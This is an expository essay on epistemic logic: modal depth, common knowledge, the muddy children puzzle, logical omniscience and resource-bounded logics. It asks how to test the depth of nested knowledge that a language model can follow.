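# Measuring how many levels of nested knowledge a language model can follow

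## Nested knowledge and logical omniscience

Ann knows that Ben knows about the party. Most people understand this sentence without noticing that it has two layers, one person's knowledge inside another's. A third layer is still easy to follow. Suppose the party was meant to surprise Ben. Carol, who knows that Ann knows that Ben knows, understands why Ann has stopped hiding the cake. After a few more layers, people lose track. How many layers can a language model, a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own, follow, and how could anyone tell?

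A model may answer a five-layer question correctly by following all five layers, by guessing, or, if the question is badly built, by following only two. Separating these cases requires an exact definition of a layer and the answer that a reasoner with no limits would give. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, provides both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), its modern formal study began with G. H. von Wright in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the interpretation on which later work builds. The reasoners in this logic can follow any number of layers and know everything that their knowledge implies. This makes them useful as an answer key but very unrealistic as a description of a person or a machine, a problem Hintikka was aware of from the start.

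### Knowledge as truth in every possible situation

In epistemic logic, letters such as p stand for basic facts ("Ben's party is on Friday"), and the signs ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". The logic also has one operator for each agent, so K_a p means that agent a knows that p. K_a p is itself a formula, so nesting just means putting another operator in front of it. For example, if a is Ann and b is Ben, K_a K_b p ∧ ¬K_b K_a K_b p means that Ann knows that Ben knows that p, but Ben does not know that Ann knows that he knows it.

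What makes such a formula true or false? The usual answer is a possible-worlds model, which consists of a set of possible situations, or worlds, a list of the basic facts that hold in each, and for every agent a record of which worlds that agent cannot tell apart. Write w R_a v when agent a, in world w, cannot exclude being in world v. Then:

K_a φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every v such that w R_a v.

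An agent knows whatever holds in all the worlds that the agent cannot exclude. The fewer worlds remain, the more the agent knows.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the rule with a deck of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Ben get one each and the third lies face down. The six possible worlds are 12, 13, 21, 23, 31 and 32, with Ann's card first. Suppose the actual deal is 12. Ann sees only her own card, so she cannot exclude either 12 or 13. Does she know that Ben does not know that she holds card 1? Under the rule, she does if Ben lacks that knowledge in both worlds. In 12, Ben cannot exclude 32, where Ann holds card 3. In 13, he cannot exclude 23, where she holds card 2. He does not know in either world that she holds card 1, so Ann knows that he does not know.

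Ann can exclude world 23 because she can see that she is not holding card 2. The model must still include it, because she cannot exclude a world in which Ben cannot exclude world 23. Each further operator may take the evaluation one more step away from the actual situation, into worlds that nobody at the table considers possible. For any finite limit on the number of worlds, some statement about what agents know of each other's knowledge cannot be represented within that limit.

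In the card game, the worlds an agent cannot rule out depend only on what the agent has seen. Whenever this is true, R_a is an equivalence relation, which means it divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The principles of knowledge that hold in all such models make up the logic S5.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | An agent who knows "if φ then ψ", and knows φ, knows ψ | None |
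| T | K_a φ → φ | What an agent knows is true | Each world is linked to itself |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | An agent who knows something knows that it knows it | Two links in a row imply a direct link |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | An agent who does not know something knows that it does not | Two worlds linked from the same world are linked to each other |

Two rules of inference complete the system. Modus ponens yields ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Generalization yields K_a φ from φ whenever φ is a theorem, that is, something provable in the logic without further assumptions. (Axiom 4 is redundant, since it follows from the other three, but logicians tend to list it anyway.)

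Hardly anyone disputes T, but the two introspection axioms, 4 and 5, are contested. Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5, and Timothy Williamson has argued against 4 on the ground that our observations are always slightly inexact. Fagin and colleagues hold that different notions of knowledge suit different applications, and they do not look for one correct set of axioms. Together, T and 4 make K_a K_a p equivalent to K_a p, so "Ann knows that Ann knows that Ann knows" counts as one level of knowledge, not three. A test of nesting therefore adds a level only when the agent changes.

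### Counting the layers

Modal depth is the largest number of operators stacked inside one another in a formula. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, give the usual definition, which works from the inside out:

- d(p) = 0 for a basic fact p
- d(¬φ) = d(φ)
- d(φ ∧ ψ) = the larger of d(φ) and d(ψ)
- d(K_a φ) = 1 + d(φ)

Both K_a p ∧ K_b p ∧ K_c p and K_a K_b K_c p contain three knowledge operators, but the first has depth 1 and the second has depth 3, so a long question can have little nesting.

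Fagin and colleagues have an example from the Watergate affair on which, they write, most people quickly lose the thread: Dean doesn't know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. Take a for Dean, b for Nixon and p for the burglary. Not knowing whether something is so means being unable to exclude it and being unable to exclude its opposite, which gives

¬K_a ¬(K_b K_a K_b p) ∧ ¬K_a ¬(¬K_b K_a K_b p).

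The innermost chain has depth 3, and Dean's own operator brings it to 4. The source's claim that most people get lost here is an impression, with no reported experiment to support it. The "whether" and the negations, which modal depth doesn't count, may well cause some of the difficulty.

### Common knowledge and public announcements

For a driver to be safe, she needs to know that red means stop and that the other drivers know it, and they need to know that she knows it. E p means "everyone in the group knows p", E^2 p means "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on. The group has common knowledge of p, written C p, when E^k p holds for every k. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis, in a 1967 report, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in a 1969 book on conventions.

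In a possible-worlds model, E^k p holds at a world when p is true in every world k steps away, where each step may follow any agent's links. C p, which is equivalent to the whole infinite list, holds when p is true in every world reachable in any number of steps. No formula built from the K operators alone can express C p, because any such formula has a finite depth and the layer beyond that depth might fail.

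The standard way to create common knowledge is a public announcement, a true statement made to all agents at once that they all accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) models the announcement of φ by removing every world in which φ is false, keeping the links among the remaining worlds, and evaluating statements again in the resulting model. If φ is a basic fact, it is now true in every remaining world and is therefore common knowledge.

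Fagin and colleagues stress that common knowledge arises all at once because the event is public, and that agents do not deduce E p, E^2 p and the rest one after another. Suppose someone shouts a fact across a room where everyone can hear and see everyone else. The answer to "does Ann know that Ben knows that Carol knows it?" is yes, and it would still be yes if the question had fifty names in it. A model could get all of these questions right by noticing the shout, without following the nesting.

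### Two muddy children

The field's standard exercise, a puzzle about children with dirty faces, combines these ideas. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks repeatedly whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. Both say no the first time and yes the second.

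Each world has a two-letter name, with m for muddy and c for clean, and Alice's letter comes first. Alice cannot distinguish worlds that differ only in the first letter, and Bob cannot distinguish worlds that differ only in the second.

| Stage | Worlds left | Who would know their own state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | mm, mc, cm, cc | Nobody, in any of the four |
| After "at least one of you is muddy" | mm, mc, cm | Alice in mc, Bob in cm, nobody in mm |
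| After both say "no" | mm | Both |

The father's statement removes cc. In mc, Alice would see that Bob is clean, conclude that she is muddy, and say yes. In cm, Bob would do the same. When both children say no, their answers work as a second announcement, "neither of us knows", which removes mc and cm. Only mm is left, so at the second question both children know that they are muddy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* solves a version with three children by deleting worlds in the same way, starting from eight.

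The father told the children nothing new. Let p be "at least one of you is muddy". Alice could see Bob's mud and Bob could see hers, so both already knew p. Yet without the announcement, they could never have worked out whether they were muddy themselves. Neither child knows this in any of the four original worlds, so their "no" is true in all four and rules none of them out, however often they repeat it.

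The announcement changes what Alice knows about Bob's knowledge. Before the father speaks, Alice cannot exclude cm, and in cm Bob cannot exclude cc, where p is false. K_a K_b p is therefore false, even though K_a p is true. The announcement removes cc, the only possibility that made K_a K_b p false, so K_a K_b p becomes true. Alice needs this knowledge because she can learn from Bob's first "no" only if she knows that he knew p when he said it.

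More generally, Fagin and colleagues show that with k muddy children, E^(k-1) p holds before the father speaks, but E^k p, which the children need to solve the puzzle, does not. Each additional muddy child adds a layer, which makes the puzzle an appealing measure of nesting depth. However, people who agree about the puzzle can still report depths that differ by one, depending on how they count. Arthaud and Rinard put the depth a child needs at k-1 because they count only the layers inside what the child knows and leave out the child's own operator.

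The puzzle also depends on assumptions that the story doesn't state. The children must be truthful, attentive and able to do the reasoning, and with k muddy children, everyone must know that everyone knows, k-1 layers deep, that they are. If the three muddy children are Alice, Bob and Charlie, and Alice thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Charlie did not hear the father, she cannot answer yes the third time the father asks, even if Charlie did hear him. Someone who gives the "wrong" answer may simply have doubted one of these assumptions.

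The children's joint "no" is also an exception to the rule that announcing something makes it common knowledge. "Neither of us knows" is true when they say it but becomes false as soon as they have both heard it. The rule holds for basic facts and for any statement that stays true once everyone has heard it.

The puzzle's fame makes it a weak ready-made test for a language model. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces it to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, about a party game in which players with sooty fingers pinch each other's faces and try not to laugh. The puzzle also appears in a 1942 book of mathematical recreations, and from the 1950s onwards it was folklore, with philosophers, wives, husbands or wise men in hats in place of the children. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has very probably been trained on the rule "k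 muddy children, k rounds" many times, and it can recite that rule without reasoning about nested knowledge.

### Why the ideal agent knows too much

The children in the puzzle are assumed to be perfect logicians. In a possible-worlds model, every agent is a perfect logician even without that assumption, and the proof takes only three lines.

1. Suppose a knows φ at world w. Then φ is true in every world that a cannot exclude.
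2. Suppose ψ follows logically from φ. Then ψ is true in every world where φ is true.
3. So ψ is true in every world that a cannot exclude, and a knows ψ.

Tautologies are statements that are true whatever the facts, such as "it is raining or it is not". They hold in every world, including all the worlds that a cannot exclude, so a knows every one of them, even those that would take a person a lifetime to check. The axioms give the same result. If φ → ψ is a theorem, generalization gives K_a(φ → ψ), and axiom K then gives K_aφ → K_aψ. Knowing every tautology and every logical consequence of what one knows is called logical omniscience.

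Unlimited nesting is one form of logical omniscience. The formula ψ in the proof can have any modal depth, and the truth rule for K_a is the same whatever the depth of the formula after it. Generalization also has no depth limit. From a theorem φ it gives K_c φ, then K_b K_c φ, then K_a K_b K_c φ, and so on. Arthaud and Rinard accordingly treat the ability to reason at unbounded modal depth as a manifestation of logical omniscience. Their logic is one of the few with a depth bound, a limit on the modal depth of the formulas that an agent can know.

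Limited nesting depth is only one way to fall short of logical omniscience. In a possible-worlds model, an agent who could not handle a single K operator would still know every propositional tautology, however long. Conversely, someone might follow four layers of gossip easily but get stuck on a page of plain propositional logic. A wrong answer to a nested question can therefore come from the nesting or from the ordinary deduction the question also requires, so a test of nesting depth has to keep the ordinary deduction easy.

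Hintikka raised the difficulty early in his 1962 book. He wrote that we may not infer that someone knows q merely because they know p and p entails q, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". He responded by changing the vocabulary. In his view, someone who knows the axioms of a theory but misses a distant consequence is not inconsistent. Denying the consequence is merely "indefensible", meaning that the person would have to give up the denial once shown the proof. Critics replied that this treats a limit in the thinker as a fault in the proposition.

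Later authors were mostly less patient. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) collects some of their reactions. Hector-Neri Castañeda, in an otherwise friendly review, found Hintikka's notions of knowledge and belief much too strong. Max Hocutt remarked that real people are "logically obtuse". Robert Stalnaker's objection seems to me the most serious. He argued that an omniscient agent has no use for computation because it has nothing left to work out, so a logic that idealizes reasoning away leaves out much of what it was supposed to describe. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson restates the problem as the need for an account of knowledge that allows people to learn something new just by thinking.

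The standard logic can be defended by reading K_a φ as "φ follows from what a knows", an interpretation Hintikka mentioned but did not favour. Hector Levesque took this up in 1984 and distinguished implicit belief, which is omniscient, from the explicit belief that an agent actually has. Fagin and colleagues defend their own use of the logic in a similar spirit. The knowledge they ascribe to the parts of a computer system, including wires, is an outside observer's description and does not require a wire to be able to answer questions. This notion is good for analysing a network, but it cannot be the one used in testing a language model, because a tester relies mainly on the model's answers to questions. An omniscient agent's answer can still serve as the correct one, but how close a real system gets to it is an empirical matter.

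### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists came to nested attitudes through research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and other mental states to others and to reason with them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. The classic test uses a false belief because a correct answer about a true one is weak evidence of theory of mind. If Sally is right about where a marble is, a child can say where she thinks it is just by looking at the marble.

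In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge says the box. The question involves one layer of belief, so the task is first-order.

For a second-order task, change one detail. Sally, outside, watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her. Now there are three questions to ask:

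- Where is the marble? In the box.
- Where does Sally think it is? In the box.
- Where does Anne think that Sally thinks it is? In the basket.

Logicians write belief with an operator B_a, which obeys the same truth rule as K_a but without axiom T, since beliefs can be false. The usual logic of belief requires only that an agent's beliefs be consistent. With s for Sally, a for Anne and p for "the marble is in the basket", the three answers are ¬p, B_s ¬p and B_a B_s p. Someone who drops the outer layer of the last question, or both layers, wrongly answers "the box", as a second-order question should ensure. But someone who ignores Sally and Anne and always names the place where the marble started gets both the first-order and second-order tasks right.

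## Choosing which limit on a reasoner to model

Someone who hears the story in which Sally watches through the window might wrongly answer that Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the box. They may not have considered Anne's view, they may have forgotten that Anne didn't notice Sally, or they may have started to work it out and given up halfway. Logicians have modified standard epistemic logic to allow for failures roughly like these. Each modification limits a different resource and so allows different mistakes, but most predict nothing about nesting.

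A repair can also go too far. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, sets two requirements:

- Non-closure: there is no rule of logic (apart from trivial ones) for which the agent automatically knows everything that repeated use of the rule would yield.
- Non-ignorance: an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference, and knows the rule, can draw the conclusion given sufficient resources.

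Someone who knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, can work out that it is cold, but they need not know a very long conjunction just because they know each of its parts. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, Ho Ngoc Duc objects that many logics designed to avoid omniscience can equally well describe "complete idiots", who cannot draw even the most elementary inference.

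Rasmussen reports an argument by Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago against the possibility of the obvious compromise, an agent who knows all the easy consequences of what they know but not the hard ones. A hard proof is a chain of easy steps. If an agent knows the premises but not the conclusion, the chain has a first line they don't know, which follows by one easy step from lines they do know. So an agent who knows every easy consequence also knows every hard one, and is therefore logically omniscient.

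### Filtering what the agent knows

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in the 1980s that an agent must be aware of a statement in order to know it. In their models, each agent a has a set A_a(w) of formulas that a is aware of in world w, and the truth rule gets a second condition:

K_a φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every v such that w R_a v, and φ is in A_a(w).

Say Ann knows that the back door is open, and that if it is open, the dog is out. So the dog is out in every world she cannot exclude. But if "the dog is out" is missing from her awareness set, she doesn't know it.

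If the awareness set can be anything, Ann may never draw any conclusions, which violates non-ignorance. One could require that anyone aware of a formula is also aware of its parts. But "the dog is out" is part of the conditional, so Ann would then automatically know it and everything else that follows by modus ponens, which violates non-closure.

Awareness can impose a depth bound. If A_a(w) contains exactly the formulas of modal depth n or less, agent a knows nothing deeper. The parts of a formula are never deeper than the whole, so this set meets the requirement about parts. The agent is still omniscient about everything down to depth n. (Mamoru Kaneko and Nobu-Yuki Suzuki, and later Arthaud and Rinard, built logics around a limit on depth.) But the idea of awareness gives no more reason to choose this set than one that contains formulas of depth 4 and none of depth 3.

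Another repair, which Hintikka took up in 1975, keeps the old truth rule and adds impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic may fail. Each impossible world has a list of the sentences true in it, so p and q can be on the list while p ∧ q is not. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of Alice, who does not know whether some large number n is prime. If n is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so the standard model wrongly implies that she knows it. Adding an impossible world in which n is composite blocks the inference and reflects that Alice considers both answers open. Rasmussen finds the same dilemma here as with awareness. If the impossible worlds follow no rules, the agent may be unable to infer anything, and if they follow some rule, the agent knows everything that can be derived from its knowledge by applying that rule repeatedly.

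Algorithmic knowledge, due to Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives the agent a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when queried about a formula. K_a φ is true when the answer is "yes". Halpern and Pucella apply this to an eavesdropper who can split messages into parts and decrypt them with keys she has, but cannot otherwise break a code. Without the key, she doesn't know what an encrypted message says, even if a mathematician with unlimited time could work it out. How much such an agent knows depends entirely on the algorithm, and can range from nothing to omniscience.

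Halpern and Pucella review a proof that these devices are interchangeable in one sense. For any finite list of formulas, there is an awareness model, an impossible-worlds model and an algorithmic model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. In the awareness model, the agent excludes every world. Every formula is then vacuously true in the worlds that remain, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows.

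A language model that answers correctly at depths 1, 2 and 5 but fails at 3 and 4 is compatible with all of these repairs. They make testable predictions only when the modeller says in advance where the awareness set, the impossible worlds or the algorithm comes from, which Halpern and Pucella treat as the main practical problem.

The equivalence breaks down if the agent has to leave at least one logically possible world open. An agent limited only by awareness then cannot know both p and ¬p, because both would have to be true in that world. The two approaches differ further when probabilities are added. In awareness models, equivalent statements always have the same probability, and the probabilities of p and ¬p add up to 1. Neither has to hold in impossible-worlds models, so they can represent someone who gives a 70% chance that n is prime and a 50% chance that it isn't, while awareness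 models cannot. Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, so a tester could look for this kind of incoherence.

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, raise the more basic objection that these models don't quantify how much reasoning a task requires. They illustrate this with an adult who loses at tic-tac-toe. In an awareness model, the player overlooked a move. In an impossible-worlds model, the player was guarding against a position that cannot arise. In an algorithmic-knowledge model, perhaps the player's algorithm can't count to three. These explanations work just as well for chess, so none accounts for the fact that many people have learned never to lose at tic-tac-toe, while nobody has managed this at chess.

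### Charging for each step

Duc's remedy is to limit how often an agent can apply rules, and not which rules the agent has. One of Duc's logics adds an operator ⟨F_a⟩, where ⟨F_a⟩φ means that φ is true after some reasoning by a. Axiom K then becomes

K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ) → ⟨F_a⟩K_a ψ.

Ann knows that the door is open and what that implies. She does not yet know that the dog is out, but she can work it out by thinking. This meets both of Rasmussen's requirements. It is also rather generous, since Ann can eventually reach any propositional tautology. The logic does not record how long she takes, so it still treats chess as no harder than tic-tac-toe. Artemov and Kuznets add that ⟨F_a⟩ cannot appear inside a knowledge operator. As a result, the logic has a serious gap for a study of nesting, because it cannot express "Ben knows that Ann could work it out" and matches ordinary epistemic logic only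 for formulas of modal depth 1.

Duc also proposes numbering the knowledge operators. K^0 φ means that the agent already knows φ, and K^n φ means that n steps of reasoning are enough to reach it. Ann might have K^0 for both premises about the dog but only K^1 for the conclusion. Artemov and Kuznets regard Duc's approach as progress on the chess problem but unfinished, with no convenient semantics. They also point out that "n steps are enough" assumes the agent picks the right n steps. Timed modal epistemic logic is similar, but its number stands for the time at which the agent knows the formula.

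Rasmussen tracks the individual rules. ⟨R⟩^λ φ means that φ is true after some application of rule R at cognitive cost λ. Suppose Mary knows ¬¬p, "it is not the case that it isn't raining", and p → q, "if it is raining, I should wear a coat". Rasmussen proves

K¬¬p ∧ K(p → q) → ⟨DN⟩^ν ⟨MP⟩^μ ⟨CI⟩^κ K(p ∧ q).

Mary removes the double negation at cost ν, applies modus ponens at cost μ, and joins the results at cost κ. She knows p ∧ q only after completing all three steps, so her knowledge is not closed under any of the rules, even though she can use them. The logic assumes that she forgets nothing and that the facts don't change while she thinks. It has only one agent, so it cannot represent Mary's beliefs about other people's beliefs.

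It also sets no limit on the resources an agent can use. *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021) adds one, building on the step-by-step systems of *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017). Each agent has a capacity for each resource, such as time or memory. Applying a rule uses some of that capacity, and an agent can take a step only if enough is left. If Mary's three steps use 1, 2 and 1 units of a resource (invented figures) and her capacity is 3, she realizes that she should wear a coat but can't derive the conjunction.

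Solaki's version for several agents includes rules for attributing an inference to somebody else. For example, suppose Ann believes that Ben believes the cake is in the kitchen or the garage, and that Ben believes it isn't in the kitchen. With some effort, she can conclude that Ben believes it is in the garage. A separate rule, which takes its own amount of effort, lets her make the same inference about what Ben thinks Carol believes. Introspection, the step from B_a φ to B_a B_a φ, also takes effort, so repeating the same agent adds a layer, unlike in S5.

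In Solaki's account, reasoning stops when it takes too much effort, with no fixed cutoff. Solaki objects to logics that simply allow n steps because it is hard to say why n steps should be manageable and n + 1 too many, and one could ask the same about a fixed depth bound. A fixed bound implies the same ceiling whatever else the question involves, whereas a limit on total effort implies that someone who has just worked through a long deduction has less left for reasoning about other people's beliefs and will reach a lower depth. The size of this effect depends on how much effort each rule takes, which Solaki proposes to take from psychological experiments on how hard people find particular rules. Until someone has measured how much effort it takes to attribute beliefs at each depth, the logic doesn't predict any particular ceiling.

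### Limits on memory and messages

Rasmussen makes a strong assumption that nothing is forgotten. Take an agent with room for just two formulas, p ∨ q and ¬p. It can infer q, but it has to drop one of them to store it. If it drops ¬p and needs that premise again later, it cannot continue, although every step was easy. A memory bound blocks inferences that need many premises at once, however simple the rules. This limit fits Rasmussen's two requirements fairly well, because the agent can reason but never holds more than a finite part of what follows from its premises.

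Solaki summarizes a logic with such bounds that Natasha Alechina and co-authors published in 2008. Its agents can draw inferences, introspect, and attribute both activities to others. The logic limits their memory, the amount of communication and, separately, the level of nesting. Communication matters when the premises are spread over several agents. If Ann has p ∨ q and Ben has ¬p, neither can infer q until one sends the other a message, which an agent that has used up its messages can't do. The nesting limit is a stipulation and doesn't follow from the limits on memory or messages, although one might expect a long belief chain to take up more memory than a short one.

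A model can also divide the reasoner's memory. *A Temporal Module for Logical Frameworks* (2019) describes a logic that keeps beliefs in short-term memory and implications in long-term memory. For example, "if it rains, the match is off" is in long-term memory. Seeing rain adds "it is raining" to short-term memory, and inference then adds "the match is off". Philippe Balbiani and colleagues have a logic with a similar division, but Solaki objects that its background knowledge is still omniscient, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from it.

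### The length of a proof

Artemov and Kuznets doubt that any yes-or-no filter can make an agent both rational and free of omniscience, and they treat omniscience as a matter of degree. Their test for a logic of knowledge, defined in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, limits how much work it can take to prove a known statement, relative to the length of the claim that it is known. A logic passes if there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid statement A of the form "F is known", F has a proof no longer than P(|A|), where |A| is the length of A. A stronger version also requires an algorithm that finds such a proof in polynomial time.

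The usual epistemic logics almost certainly fail even the weaker test. K F is only one symbol longer than F, so if such a logic passed, every valid formula would have a fairly short proof. This would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Passing the stronger test would mean P = NP.

Justification logics do pass. They replace K F with t:F, where t is a record of the reason for F, and their counterpart of axiom K is

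s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s · t):G).

If s is Mary's reason for thinking that rain calls for a coat, and t is her reason for thinking that it is raining, then s · t is her reason for wearing one. A conclusion that takes a long proof has a long reason. Mary can still reach such a conclusion, but a statement that she knows it must include the reason, so the statement is also long and shows how much reasoning the conclusion took.

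The test applies to logics, so a tester cannot run it on an agent's answers. It also makes nesting look easy, because generalization puts another K operator in front of any theorem, and each further layer therefore adds only one line to the proof.

### Is nesting what makes a problem hard?

Duc rejects modal depth as a way to separate the obvious consequences, which any rational agent should know, from the rest, because many theorems have depth 1 but are "far from obvious". For example, a propositional formula φ can encode the rules and clues of a difficult sudoku, and ψ can encode the claim that the top left cell contains a 7. If the solution has a 7 there, φ → ψ is a tautology, and "Ann knows that φ → ψ" has depth 1, but Ann may need an hour to work it out. In contrast, "Ann knows that Ben knows that Carol knows that Dan knows that p implies p" has depth 4 and is trivial. Duc also rejects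 proof length, because it depends on the proof system.

This objection seems decisive against depth as a general measure of difficulty, but it is weaker against depth as a measure of one particular skill. A test of how many digits people can remember is still useful even though some three-digit numbers are hard to factor. Keeping the ordinary deduction easy avoids the problem in the sudoku example, but other features may also make questions about nested knowledge hard.

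Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, studied this for an ideal solver. The solver is given a possible-worlds model of the initial situation, a sequence of actions, and a statement about somebody's beliefs, and must decide whether the statement is true after the actions. False-belief tasks are instances of this problem. Each action consists of one or more events that may be taking place, together with a record of which events each agent cannot tell apart. For instance, when Anne moves the marble behind Sally's back, one event is the move and the other is that nothing happens, which is all Sally considers possible. Each world after an action is a pair of an old world and an event that could occur in it, so an action with two events can double the number of worlds.

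The full problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Van de Pol and colleagues then asked which features make it so hard. They considered the number of agents, basic facts, actions, and events per action; the size of the statement and of the conditions for events; and the modal depth of the statement.

Limiting modal depth does not help, because the problem is NP-hard even at depth 1, which means that no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the story. A series of actions creates one world for every way of making the puzzle's variables true or false, and further actions check the puzzle's conditions in each world. The final question is only whether some world passed, so all the difficulty is in the story.

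The only limit found to make the problem tractable is a combined limit on the number of events per action, e, and the number of actions, u. The solving time is then at most e^u times a polynomial in the size of the input. With four events per action, e^u is 64 for three actions and over a million for ten. Once the solver has the final set of worlds, checking the statement takes time polynomial in the number of worlds and the length of the statement, whatever its depth. A computer using this method can therefore easily answer a question fifty layers deep about a short, simple story.

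Van de Pol and colleagues examined the idea, which they call folklore in cognitive science, that a high order of theory of mind makes the problem intractable. Their results don't support it. They add that nesting may still be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory. It may also be hard for language models for other reasons, since they need not list all the worlds and check them one by one. The results also concern the worst cases, and a typical test story is much simpler than a disguised logic puzzle. Still, the results point to a confound. If the deeper questions in a test come with longer stories and more hidden events, a drop in accuracy may be due to the stories.

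The table compares the repairs by what a tester could observe.

| Limited resource | Device | Observable prediction | Prediction about nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Awareness set | The agent misses conclusions it has not thought of, and mentioning them should help | None, unless the modeller leaves deep formulas out of the set |
| Grasp of what is possible | Impossible worlds | The agent treats impossible cases as open, and its probabilities may be incoherent | None, unless the modeller chooses the worlds to produce one |
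| Available methods | Knowledge algorithm | The agent succeeds where its method works and fails elsewhere | None until someone specifies the algorithm |
| Steps or time | Duc's operators, timed modal epistemic logic | More time to think gives more correct answers | No ceiling on depth |
| Effort per rule | Rasmussen's priced rules | Conclusions that need more or costlier rules come later | None, since there is only one agent |
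| Total effort | Solaki's costs and capacities | Hard deduction leaves less capacity for other people's beliefs | Yes, but the ceiling depends on costs that someone has to measure |
| Memory and messages | Bounds by Alechina and co-authors | The agent fails when it needs too many premises at once or cannot obtain one | Yes, through a separate limit on nesting |
| Length of proof | Artemov and Kuznets' test | None, since the test applies to logics | None |

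## Putting a limit on nesting depth into logic

Mamoru Kaneko and Nobu-Yuki Suzuki built a limit on nesting depth into a logic to study games. A player who has to predict an opponent's move may need to consider what the opponent predicts in turn. In *Bounded interpersonal inferences and decision making*, Kaneko and Suzuki (2002) asked how little of this reasoning a decision requires. Their limit is a list, which they call an epistemic structure in *Epistemic models of shallow depths and decision making in games* (Kaneko and Suzuki, 2003).

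### Listing the permitted chains

An epistemic structure contains chains of agents, such as (Ann), (Ann, Ben) and (Ann, Ben, Carol). "Ann believes that Ben believes that p" is a formula of the logic if and only if the structure contains (Ann, Ben). If a chain is in the structure, so is every shorter chain made by removing agents from its end. The structure might contain (Ann, Ben, Carol) but not (Ann, Carol, Ben), so no single number describes Ann's limit, which depends on which agents are involved and in what order.

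The logic, GL_EF, has two such lists, which Kline (2012) sets out in *Evaluations of Epistemic Components for Resolving the Muddy Children Puzzle*. One limits the beliefs it can express. The other, which may be shorter, limits whose point of view an agent can reason from. Suppose Ann believes that Ben believes the dog is out, and also that Ben believes the gate is open if the dog is out. If (Ann, Ben) is on both lists, she can conclude that Ben believes the gate is open. If the chain is missing from the list for inferences, she can hold both beliefs about Ben but cannot combine them to reach that conclusion. A language model that correctly repeats a nested belief from a story but cannot work out what follows from it would fit this description.

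Kline used the logic to find out exactly what the three muddy children need. Alice, for example, starts out believing that Bob believes that Charlie believes that at least one of them is muddy. She also has beliefs about what the children can see and when they raise their hands, which they do once they believe they are muddy. When Charlie doesn't raise a hand at the first question, Alice concludes that Bob believes that she or Bob is muddy. When Bob doesn't raise a hand at the second question, she concludes that she is muddy, and raises her own hand at the third.

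Kline proves that, within this set-up, no solution is quicker and every solution needs the chain (Alice, Bob, Charlie). Alice needs nothing deeper, so she doesn't need common knowledge. She also doesn't need the belief that Bob and Charlie are muddy, although she can see that they are. Kline includes Alice's own beliefs in the count, so the depth is 3 here and n for n muddy children. Arthaud and Rinard don't include them, so the same solution has depth 2 by their count.

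### One bound for two people

Hu and Kaneko (2024), in *Epistemic Logic of Reciprocal Empathy*, replace the lists with a number β, the greatest depth any formula may have, and consider only two people. Their example comes from David Lewis. Ben has to leave before he and Ann have finished their business, so he tells her he will return to the same place tomorrow. Ann expects Ben to return, Ben expects Ann to expect this, and Ann expects Ben to expect her to expect it. Lewis thought there might be "one or two orders more".

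To describe such cases, Hu and Kaneko add an operator for what a person perceives, including the other person's perception. If Ann and Ben perceive the same fact p, the operator obeys

Pc_a p ↔ B_a(p ∧ Pc_b p) and Pc_b p ↔ B_b(p ∧ Pc_a p).

Putting the second formula into the first gives

Pc_a p ↔ B_a(p ∧ B_b(p ∧ Pc_a p)).

Ann imagines Ben's perspective, in which Ben imagines hers, so her reasoning returns to where it started. Pc_a p has depth 1, and the right-hand side adds two layers, so the depth limit β must be at least 3 for the logic to express the loop.

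The loop never ends, so Pc_a p implies B_a p, B_a B_b p, B_a B_b B_a p and every longer alternation. With β = 3, the logic can express only three of these, but its truth rule for Pc_a p still covers belief chains of every length. Hu and Kaneko call this "latent infinity". A reasoner with a low ceiling can therefore hold a belief equivalent to endless nesting if every layer repeats the same pattern. This makes a test that uses promises made face to face about as useless for locating a ceiling as one that uses the fact shouted across a room.

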